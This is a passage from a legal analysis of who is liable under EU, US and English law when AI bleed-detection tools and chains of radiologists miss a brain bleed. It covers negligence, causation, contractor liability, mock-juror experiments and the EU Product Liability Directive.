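American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 14. The nearest rule for hospitals, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper charts and formulas as well as AI. The rule does not require human review.

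Since May 2025, these programs have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. One such tool is a formula that adjusts a kidney test for the patient's race. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the ruling was not about decision support tools.

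A head-scan tool that analyzes only the image might not use any of these characteristics as an input. The general ban on discrimination could still apply if the tool missed more bleeds in older patients. If it missed bleeds equally often in everyone, the hospital could comply with the rule no matter how many the tool missed.

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on that ground. They must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must also consider the patient's own circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups.

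SB 1120 would apply if an insurer refused to pay for the man's hospital stay. It does not apply to the reading of his scan or to bail. Because it is a state insurance law, it also generally does not bind employers that fund their own health plans.

### Whether the rules name anyone

| Rule | Who has the duty | Human review | Person who must answer for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | The system must allow it | None |
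| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | The deployer must assign overseers | None, though the deployer has to choose the overseers |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Two people must confirm a match | None, though the logs identify both people |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organization responsible for the data | Limits decisions without it | None |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health program | Not required | None |
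| SB 1120 | Insurer | A licensed professional must decide | The professional responsible for the denial, under a related provision |

Penalties under the AI Act apply to "operators", a term that includes providers and deployers. A radiologist employed by a hospital is neither, but a doctor who buys a tool for her own practice could be a deployer. Compensation for an injured patient depends mainly on negligence and product liability law.

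Of the EU provisions, the biometric rule comes closest to naming individuals. Article 12, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the system to log who verified each match. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could identify both people who verified the match, but the log would not make either of them liable.

The American discrimination rule has a similar limit. A related regulation requires health programs with 15 or more employees to appoint a coordinator to handle complaints and oversee compliance, but the coordinator is not accountable for clinical mistakes.

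California goes further in an older provision in the same section of its health code, which requires an insurer that denies care to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Penalties still fall on the insurer. A named physician could approve a denial without reading the file, but the treating doctor can call and ask what the physician read.

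## How negligence law divides liability among clinicians and hospitals

When several reviewers fail a patient, the patient usually has to sue for negligence to get compensation. The patient must prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused them an injury that a court can compensate. These requirements are broadly the same in American states and in England, but in the United States a jury usually decides whether a doctor was careless, while in England a judge decides alone.

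### A duty to a patient the radiologist never met

The remote radiologist probably owed the man a duty of care, despite never having met or spoken to him. American courts generally hold that a radiologist who agrees to read a patient's scan owes the patient that duty.

Some courts have gone further. In Stanley v. McCarver (2004), a radiologist read a nurse's chest X-ray for an employer and reported an abnormality to the employer. Nobody told the nurse, who was later diagnosed with lung cancer. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the radiologist could owe her a duty even though she was not his patient. In Warren v. Dinter (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital doctor who had only discussed a woman's case by telephone with a nurse practitioner.

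In many states, a doctor who gives a colleague informal advice owes the patient no duty, so if the emergency physician had texted a radiologist friend for an opinion, the friend might not be liable. The remote radiologist's position is different because the hospital was paying for a report on this particular man. For the same reason, an English judge would very probably find that the remote radiologist owed him a duty.

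### Careful and careless misses

A missed bleed does not by itself prove negligence. The man would need an expert to testify that a reasonably competent radiologist, working in the same circumstances, would have reported the blood. The defense would call its own expert to testify that the layer of blood was too thin to expect a competent radiologist to report it.

Jurors find it hard to separate an understandable miss from a careless one. Brady's *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2017) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that lay jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and are then reluctant to excuse a specialist who missed it. Brady connects this with hindsight bias. One way to reduce the bias is to give expert witnesses the scan in a batch with others, without telling them which one led to a lawsuit.

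Haste may be easier to prove. *Teleradiology and malpractice* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a $15.5 million verdict against a remote radiologist who read two CT scans in five minutes and missed a broken neck. The patient became quadriplegic, and the speed of the reading was central to the claim. The time stamps a hospital keeps to improve its workflow could therefore become evidence against its radiologists.

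The same commentary discusses Schaffer and colleagues' analysis of American malpractice claims from 2010 to 2022. Communication failures appeared in 25.9% of claims involving remote readings and 12.6% of other radiology claims. Deaths appeared in 35.6% of the remote claims and 19.7% of the others. Alhasan and colleagues reply that remote radiologists read more urgent scans at night, and that Schaffer's team did not adjust for this. One member of Alhasan's group works for a teleradiology company, but the objection is sound. Claims data also can't be used to measure how often remote radiologists make mistakes, because the data leave out every reading that nobody sued over.

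England traditionally gives doctors more protection. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what they did as proper. Since Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), judges have been able to reject a professional opinion that has no logical basis. In Muller v King's College Hospital (2017), a judge doubted that the Bolam test suited a specialist who had missed a cancer under the microscope. Doctors can reasonably disagree about treatment, but whether a cancer is visible on a slide is a question of fact. A thin layer of blood on a scan raises much the same problem.

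The emergency physician has a better defense than the remote radiologist, because doctors ordinarily may rely on a specialist's report. The patient would have to show that a careful physician would have kept him in the hospital despite the report.

### When each reviewer says the others would have missed it

The usual test of causation is whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1968), a doctor sent a sick night watchman away without examining him. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital was not liable because treatment would have come too late to save him.

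Each reviewer in a chain may try a similar defense, based on a colleague's likely mistake. Suppose that Dina, Emil and Farah all carelessly pass a report that misses a visible bleed. If one objection would have stopped the report, Dina cannot defend herself by saying that Emil and Farah were going to miss the bleed too, because their mistakes would not have mattered if she had objected. The remote radiologist also lacks this defense if the emergency physician would have kept the man in the hospital after reading that there was blood.

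The defense is stronger if it takes two objections to stop the report, because no single objection would then have changed the outcome. Under the ordinary test of causation, none of the three careless people would count as having caused the harm.

American courts have long had an answer to a simpler version of this problem, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats each fire as a cause. It extends the idea to acts that are sufficient only in combination. In its example, three people each lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. All three count as causes, even though the weight of any two would have been enough. The same reasoning would make Dina, Emil and Farah causes of the missed bleed, as the NESS test does.

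English judges also make exceptions to the ordinary test, but they have not settled how far these go. In a 2021 case about insurance for pandemic losses, the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, and thought each person could count as a cause. A patient's lawyer could use the same reasoning, but a judge might decline to extend it from insurance to medicine.

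Causation is harder to establish when two parties in sequence both fail to act. Suppose a remote radiologist sees blood but never telephones, and the hospital had given out a number that no longer works. The radiologist can say that a call would have failed, and the hospital can say that nobody tried to call. In Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams (1928), which concerned a rental car with bad brakes, the Alabama Supreme Court reasoned that the company's failure to repair the brakes did not cause a collision if the driver had never tried to use them. The hospital could rely on the same reasoning. Under the Restatement's approach, the radiologist and the hospital might both be liable.

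In Wright v Cambridge Medical Group (2011), a family doctor referred a baby with a serious infection to a hospital two days late, and the hospital then gave her poor care. The practice argued that the hospital would have treated her just as badly two days earlier, but the English Court of Appeal held that this could not excuse the delay.

The difference matters if the man accuses his hospital of failing to arrange a second reading at night. In the redesigned workflow, the second radiologist had a 40% chance of catching a bleed that the tool and the first radiologist had missed. The man has to prove that a second reading would more likely than not have caught his bleed, so 40% is too low. But careless misses by second radiologists lower that figure. If a court disregards them, as in Wright, the man needs evidence of how many careful radiologists would have seen this bleed. If seven in ten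 would have, his claim against the hospital can proceed.

### What five hours cost the patient

The man also has to show that keeping him in the hospital at three would have improved his outcome. Doctors could have stopped or reversed the blood thinners and repeated the scan, but some bleeds grow despite treatment.

Suppose he would have had a 45% chance of a full recovery if he had stayed, and had a 15% chance by the time he returned. On the traditional rule, he recovers nothing for his lasting disability, because even with proper care he would probably not have recovered fully. Some American states instead compensate a patient for the lost chance. Massachusetts adopted this approach in Matsuyama v. Birnbaum (2008), in which a doctor had failed to detect stomach cancer. The calculation is

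full damages × (chance with proper care − chance after the mistake)

If full damages for the disability are $1,000,000, the man would receive $1,000,000 × (0.45 − 0.15), or $300,000. The House of Lords rejected this approach for medical injuries in England in Gregg v Scott (2005), by three judges to two.

With a 60% chance of recovery under proper care, the patient could meet the traditional rule and claim the full amount. A small disagreement between experts about that chance can therefore affect the amount more than a disagreement about who was careless.

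### The hospital and the remote contractor

An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if it did nothing wrong itself. This vicarious liability would cover the staff radiologist, and the emergency physician if the hospital employs her. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the patient must first prove that the individual clinician was negligent. So even if the employer pays, the clinician is still found at fault.

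The remote radiologist works for another company, so the hospital is not automatically liable for the report. The reading company is automatically liable if it employs the radiologist, but it may use independent contractors instead. An American patient may then sue the hospital under apparent agency, a doctrine that can make a hospital liable for contractors whom patients reasonably believe to be its staff. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule to an emergency physician in Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital (1993).

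The rule suits remote reading well because the man went to the hospital for care, did not choose the radiologist and probably never knew that the reading company existed. The hospital might produce a consent form stating that some of its doctors were independent. States differ on how much such a form matters, and the man may not have read it, since he had a head injury and it was one in the morning.

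A hospital also has duties of its own. In Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four of them:

- keeping its facilities and equipment safe and adequate
- choosing and retaining competent physicians
- overseeing everyone who practices medicine "within its walls"
- adopting and enforcing adequate rules for patient care

The third duty is hard to apply to a radiologist in another city. The other duties could cover the missing archive of earlier scans, the choice of reading company and the decision to leave the second reading until morning. The man could pursue such a claim even if a jury found that each reviewer had done their best with what they had.

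In Darnley v Croydon Health Services (2018), the UK Supreme Court held a hospital trust liable because a receptionist had given a patient misleading information about the wait. The receptionist told the man, who had a head injury, that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse should have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage from a bleed.

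English law is less certain about contractors. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that vicarious liability does not cover the acts of people who are truly in business on their own account. But in Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), it held that some organizations with vulnerable people in their care, including hospital patients, keep their duty of care when they delegate an essential part of that care. The man could argue that reading his scan was an essential part of the emergency department's care of him. The hospital might cite Farraj v King's Healthcare (2009), in which a London hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's mistake. But the claimants in that case were parents who had sent a sample from Jordan and were not in the hospital's care.

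### Who pays when one party cannot

Suppose the man wins $1,000,000. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to the remote radiologist, 50% to the hospital for the way it organized night readings and 30% to the manufacturer of the AI tool. The radiologist's insurance has lapsed and they cannot pay anything. (The manufacturer's share assumes a successful product liability claim.)

Under joint and several liability, an injured patient can collect the full damages from any one of the liable clinicians or hospitals. Whoever pays can then seek contribution, which means asking the others for their shares. Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share, and the patient bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

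| Rule | Hospital's final cost | Manufacturer's final cost | The man receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, man collects from the hospital | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $625,000 | $375,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several only | $500,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| Several only, hospital also liable for the radiologist | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

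In the first row, the hospital pays $1,000,000, recovers $300,000 from the manufacturer and never gets the radiologist's $200,000. In the second row, a court divides that $200,000 50 to 30, so the hospital bears $125,000 of it and the manufacturer $75,000.

The last row shows why the radiologist's status matters. In a several-only state, even though everyone's conduct that night is the same, the man recovers $200,000 more if a court rules that the hospital is liable for the radiologist's negligence.

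Many states mix the rules. Iowa keeps joint liability for a defendant with at least 50% of the fault, but only for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings. Texas generally requires more than 50%. The hospital in the example would be jointly liable for the man's economic losses in Iowa but not in Texas. If the jury had found it 51% at fault, it would be jointly liable in Texas too, although jurors have no formula that could justify a difference of one percentage point.

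England uses joint and several liability. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who pays can claim from the others whatever share a judge considers just and equitable.

The choice between several-only and joint liability determines who bears the loss when many people share the fault, which is known as the problem of many hands. In a several-only state, a solvent defendant gains by persuading the jury to assign some of the fault to others, especially people who cannot pay. A longer chain of reviewers gives the defendant more people to blame. Joint liability protects the patient from this, but it can make a manufacturer with 30% of the fault pay nearly all the damages because the hospital has gone bankrupt.

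### Mock jurors and a flag the radiologist rejected

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Brown University and elsewhere tested how an AI result affects potential jurors. The researchers had 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who had missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

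| Version | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI (p = 0.01). When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was 50.0%, which was not significantly lower than with no AI (p = 0.33).

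Error rates made a large difference in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the differences were only 7.1 and 5.6 percentage points, and with about 136 people in each group, either could be due to chance. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes.

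That explanation fits the tool whose flags were wrong half the time better than the one whose all-clears were wrong 1% of the time. People told about the second tool may instead have concluded that it was very good, so a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but a defense lawyer would present the number differently depending on which one they accepted.

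The man's radiologist would resemble the one in the second or third row, because the tool had not flagged his scan. At Medica, about 1.4% of unflagged scans contained a bleed, close to the 1% in the experiment. If a radiologist in the veterans' program had rejected a correct flag, the defense could have told jurors that nearly 79% of the tool's flags were wrong. That rate is higher than the 50% in the experiment.

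### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), the same group, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, tested whether the order of work affected jurors. They gave 282 people a case about a 50-year-old with symptoms of a stroke. The AI tool correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and can make a bleed much worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

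Half the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and 106 of these 142 (about 75%) sided with the patient. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan once before seeing the flag and again afterwards, and 74 of these 140 (53%) sided with the patient (p = 0.0002). The second figure is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when the radiologist worked without AI.

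The radiologists in both versions rejected the same correct flag, so jurors seem to have given credit for either the extra effort or the independent opinion. The experiment does not show which, because the radiologist who recorded an opinion first also read the images twice. The difference matters to hospitals because recording an opinion first takes much less time than a full second reading. Bernstein describes the choice in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice must settle for itself.

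AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether two readings would help when the tool misses the bleed. The redesigned night reading, in which the remote radiologist records "no bleed" before seeing the tool's result, may therefore reduce errors without giving the radiologist a better defense in a case like the man's.

### Rejecting advice about treatment

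Jurors may also penalize a doctor for rejecting AI advice about treatment, particularly when the advice is conventional. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They also extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI tool recommended. The treatment harmed her in every version.

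When the tool recommended the standard dose, the 1,202 Americans rated accepting it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. The 248 German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31, almost the same difference. Experts may therefore also rate a doctor lower for rejecting a tool's advice, at least when the advice matches normal practice. But the doctor who rejected the advice also departed from the standard dose, so the lower ratings could reflect distrust of either choice.

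When the tool recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference of less than half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the German physicians, the data were compatible with a difference of up to 0.67 points in favor of accepting the advice, nearly as large as the difference for the standard dose.

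### From vignettes to verdicts

According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest take years to resolve. Random assignment makes these experiments a good test of whether a detail in a short invented case changes a reader's opinion.

In a trial, by contrast, jurors see the scan, hear experts disagree about it, listen to the radiologist and discuss the case with one another. If 12 jurors each had a 75% chance of siding with the patient, independently of the others, a majority would do so on the first vote in about 94% of juries. If each had a 53% chance, a majority would do so in about 47% of juries. Deliberation could therefore greatly widen the 22-point difference in the 2026 experiment, or the experts could make the AI result seem unimportant.

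The radiology experiments also covered only one element of a claim. Participants did not decide whether another reviewer would have missed the bleed, how much the patient should receive or how to divide the fault. The radiologist was the only defendant. Jurors who can also blame a hospital or a manufacturer may be easier on the radiologist, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### Lawsuits involving AI

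Experts told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. More cases may come soon. In the Illinois county that Berlin studied, the time between a new imaging technology and the first lawsuit about it fell from more than ten years for ultrasound to eight for CT and four for MRI.

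One decided case concerned a death in Alabama after a screening program for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the software developer escaped liability in 2023 because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

A pending Georgia case has defendants similar to those in the case of the man who fell, though the report on it mentions no AI. Tammy Carnley, who had a stroke at 47, is suing a hospital, its emergency physician and two remote medicine companies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*). She alleges that a misread CT scan delayed her treatment, and that the physician did not promptly order a scan of her blood vessels or arrange a transfer. If the physician argues that he relied on the reading, the court may have to decide how far a bedside doctor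 can rely on a remote colleague's reading.

Other suits leave clinicians out. Reason's *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems* (2026), an opinion piece, discusses a former pastor who is suing OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT told him to stay in his recliner shortly before he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Because no doctor stood between the software and the patient, the case is a poor guide to how a court would divide fault among reviewers.

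### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing liability for AI errors. Their idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but they base their explanation on how lawsuits work.

A patient's lawyer has good reason to start with the last clinician in the chain. A claim against the clinician is easier to prove than one against the manufacturer, and vicarious liability brings in an employer who can pay. Guidance from the National Health Service in England also says that a healthcare professional must make the final decision. A patient who sues the manufacturer must find a defect in an opaque system and prove that it caused the injury, which takes expensive experts. A clinician who seeks a contribution from the software company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 faces the same difficulties, and the company's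 contract may rule out such a claim.

The financial part of this argument is easy to overstate, because an employer or insurer normally pays the damages. Lawton and colleagues accept this but are also concerned about how a finding of fault affects clinicians, some of whom develop depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient. They add that a clinician who cannot find out why a tool failed may stop using it.

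Negligence law already gives clinicians some protection, because a radiologist who read the scan carefully has not breached their duty, however badly the tool performed. That protection depends on jurors recognizing careful work, which hindsight bias makes harder. But the 2025 experiment offers little evidence that jurors blame radiologists for a tool's errors. Jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed when the tool had also missed it than when there was no tool. They were harsher when the tool had detected the bleed, but that is a penalty for the radiologist's own mistake.

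Evidence about blame in general better supports Lawton and colleagues. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The penalty for rejecting a correct flag may also affect patients who never sue, because it gives radiologists who know about it a reason to order another scan whenever the tool raises a flag, even if the flag is probably false.

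Lawton and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is an insurance pool, proposed by the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham, through which clinicians and software companies would share the cost of harm. The other is to have tools predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one. The clinician would then weigh the evidence as doctors usually do, and it would be fairer to hold the clinician responsible for the choice. This approach would work better for choosing a diabetes drug than for finding a bleed, because a radiologist has no similar set of options to discuss with the patient.

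The American Medical Association (AMA) wants legislation. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents in medicine assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are close to the philosophers' conditions for blame, and they could count against a remote radiologist who had time to read the scan and full control of the report.

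In November, the AMA adopted a policy more favorable to its members. It will seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants to protect physicians who use a tool as intended, by shifting liability to the vendor or to a hospital that required them to use it.

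It seems fair to protect a physician who had no way of checking the tool. But a law that protected physicians whether they followed or rejected a tool, with no exception for carelessness, would also protect a radiologist who skimmed the scan. The man in the $1,000,000 example could not collect from an immune radiologist, just as he could not collect from a bankrupt one. In a several-only state, he would lose $200,000 unless the law moved the radiologist's share to someone else. If it moved the share to the vendor, he would first have to prove that the tool was defective, and a tool that misses a very thin bleed may still work as well as its maker claimed.

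## When the maker of the AI tool is liable

In a product liability case, the court examines how safe a product was rather than how carefully someone acted, as it would in a negligence case. A patient who sues the maker of a head-scan tool has to prove that the tool was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. Under strict product liability, he does not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless.

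A missed bleed does not prove that the tool was defective, because no tool finds every bleed. When radiologists check the tool's results, the maker can also argue that it may not need to be as accurate as one that works alone, and that its output was only advice and a professional made the decision.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because the patient can compare what happened with what a properly working tool would have done. Suppose again that a radiologist misses 60% of unflagged bleeds and 5% of flagged ones. If the tool fails to flag 100 bleeds, the radiologist misses about 60 of them, but would have missed only about 5 if the tool had flagged them all. Flags would therefore have prevented at least 55 of the 60 misses, or 92%. This assumes that flags would work as well on these bleeds as on others, so the figure may be too high if these bleeds are thinner. It is easier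 to prove that a missing flag mattered when radiologists depend more on the tool.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, older products stay under the old law, which did not mention software, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one.

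The new definition of a product includes software, and the Directive's recitals extend it to software that runs in the cloud. Under the recitals, the provider of an AI system also counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that builds its own bleed detector could be a manufacturer too, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

Information is not a product, however. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. That ruling gives the maker of a head-scan tool a weak defense for a missing flag, since the tool failed at the task it was sold to do, and the recitals recognize that software can cause damage by running. A tool that writes a whole report for the radiologist to sign is closer to the newspaper,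 but the report is still produced by running software.

The Directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination, or lost earnings on their own. A European defendant in the same position as the man arrested for burglary could not use it to claim for nine days in jail and a lost job unless he had also suffered one of those injuries.

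### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several details of this test make it harder for a maker to rely on the human reviewer:

- Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product. The recitals include a machine operator's lapse in concentration, and a tired radiologist who trusts a missing flag at one in the morning seems similar.
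- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The maker cannot escape liability just by telling radiologists to read every scan in full.
- If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts toward a finding that it is defective.

None of this settles how many bleeds a tool can miss before it counts as defective. The public may not be entitled to expect a tool to find a layer of blood a millimeter thick. A maker that had published its tool's miss rate would argue that this bleed was one of the misses it had disclosed. A better version appearing later also doesn't by itself make a tool defective. The patient would have a stronger case if the tool did worse than its maker claimed, or if an update had made it worse.

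The maker's responsibility also extends to updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but it loses that defense if the defect comes from software under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker that learned its tool was missing thin bleeds could therefore not defend itself by showing that the tool worked well when the hospital bought it.

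### Evidence and presumptions

A patient knows very little about how the tool handled his scan. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. He could ask for the score that left his scan unflagged, the threshold for a flag, and the results of tests on thin bleeds. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them.

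The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of these in his favor:

1. It presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
2. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
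3. It presumes a defect, causation or both if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that what he cannot prove is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If a tool crashed and displayed an all-clear, that would be an obvious malfunction, but if it ran normally and scored the scan just below the threshold, that probably would not be. Breaches of safety rules could include breaches of the AI Act's oversight requirements, once those apply to medical devices.

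The third presumption suits an opaque neural network best, but it will help patients more in some countries than in others. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced that a fact is true, so it is much easier to show only that a defect is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may help a patient less there. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), which should help patients in both countries.

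### When the reviewers were careless too

If several businesses are liable under the Directive for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. These businesses might include the maker of the bleed detector and an imaging company that built it into its own viewer. A hospital that only uses the tool is normally not one of them, so a claim against the hospital still depends on national law.

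Under Article 13, the maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a professional made the decision. This applies when a defect and a third party's act or omission, such as a radiologist skimming the scan, together cause the damage. The maker can seek a contribution from the hospital or the reading company afterwards, if national law allows it, but it cannot make the patient wait for the result or bear the loss if either can't pay. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone the patient is responsible for, can reduce the compensation.

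The maker can still deny that a defect contributed to the harm, for example by showing that the radiologist had switched off the flags. Article 13 applies only once the patient has established that the defect was one of the causes.

A maker also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient. The license that protected a developer in the Alabama heart-screening case, by leaving final decisions to doctors, would not do so under the Directive.

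### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries had until December 9, 2026 to write the Directive into national law. With about two months left, only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Eversheds Sutherland counted 12 more that had started and 13 that had reported no significant progress.

Germany has since joined the first two, publishing its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and service providers. This could help a patient who sues only the maker but needs logs from the remote reading company. But the court does not presume a defect if a third party refuses, and a third party may withhold its own trade secrets.

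Other countries were late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new act that would take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft law (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

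The delay matters to patients because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A judge in a country without a new act would have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as possible. If that was not enough, the patient might have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

Most of this does not apply in the United Kingdom. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software and AI as products in UK law too. It expects to report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

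### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission decided in July 2025 to withdraw the proposal and published the notice that October (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025)). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament still want such a law, while center-right members say the AI Act is enough, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

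The proposal would have done little for the man who fell. Its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a human decision-maker, on the grounds that a claimant could trace the harm to the human as easily as if no AI were involved. Research on automation bias makes that reasoning doubtful. A patient can easily identify the emergency physician, but that does not help him prove why the radiologist she relied on missed the blood.

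Since the withdrawal, the new EU presumptions help a patient who sues the maker but not one who sues the hospital or radiologist for negligence. Some patients may therefore sue the maker first, which would reverse the liability-sink pattern that Lawton and colleagues describe.

### Warnings to doctors in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. New Jersey's statute, for example, covers products that depart from their specifications, have inadequate warnings or are defectively designed. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software usually concern the design or the warnings. Many states require a patient who challenges a design to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which makes the claim resemble one for negligence.

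Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device usually fulfills its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If the maker of a head-scan tool gave radiologists accurate figures for the bleeds the tool misses, it could argue that it had no duty to warn the patient directly.

Even if the figures were misleading, the patient would still have to show that an accurate warning would have changed what the radiologist did. If the radiologist defends himself by testifying that he reads every scan the same way, whatever the tool's error rate, he also helps the maker by suggesting that a warning would have made no difference.

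It is uncertain how well the doctrine fits software, because it assumes that a doctor receives the warning, understands the risk and chooses the product for a particular patient. The remote radiologist did not choose the tool and may never have seen the manual. The emergency physician usually does not know what the tool found. Triage software also gives the radiologist no score, so nobody can weigh the risk for one scan as a doctor weighs the risk of a drug for one patient.

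Some judges would require the maker of an AI tool to warn the hospital that chose it, as well as the doctor who uses it. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it, even if it had warned the surgeon. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital that sets the tool's threshold for flagging scans and decides who reads the unflagged ones.

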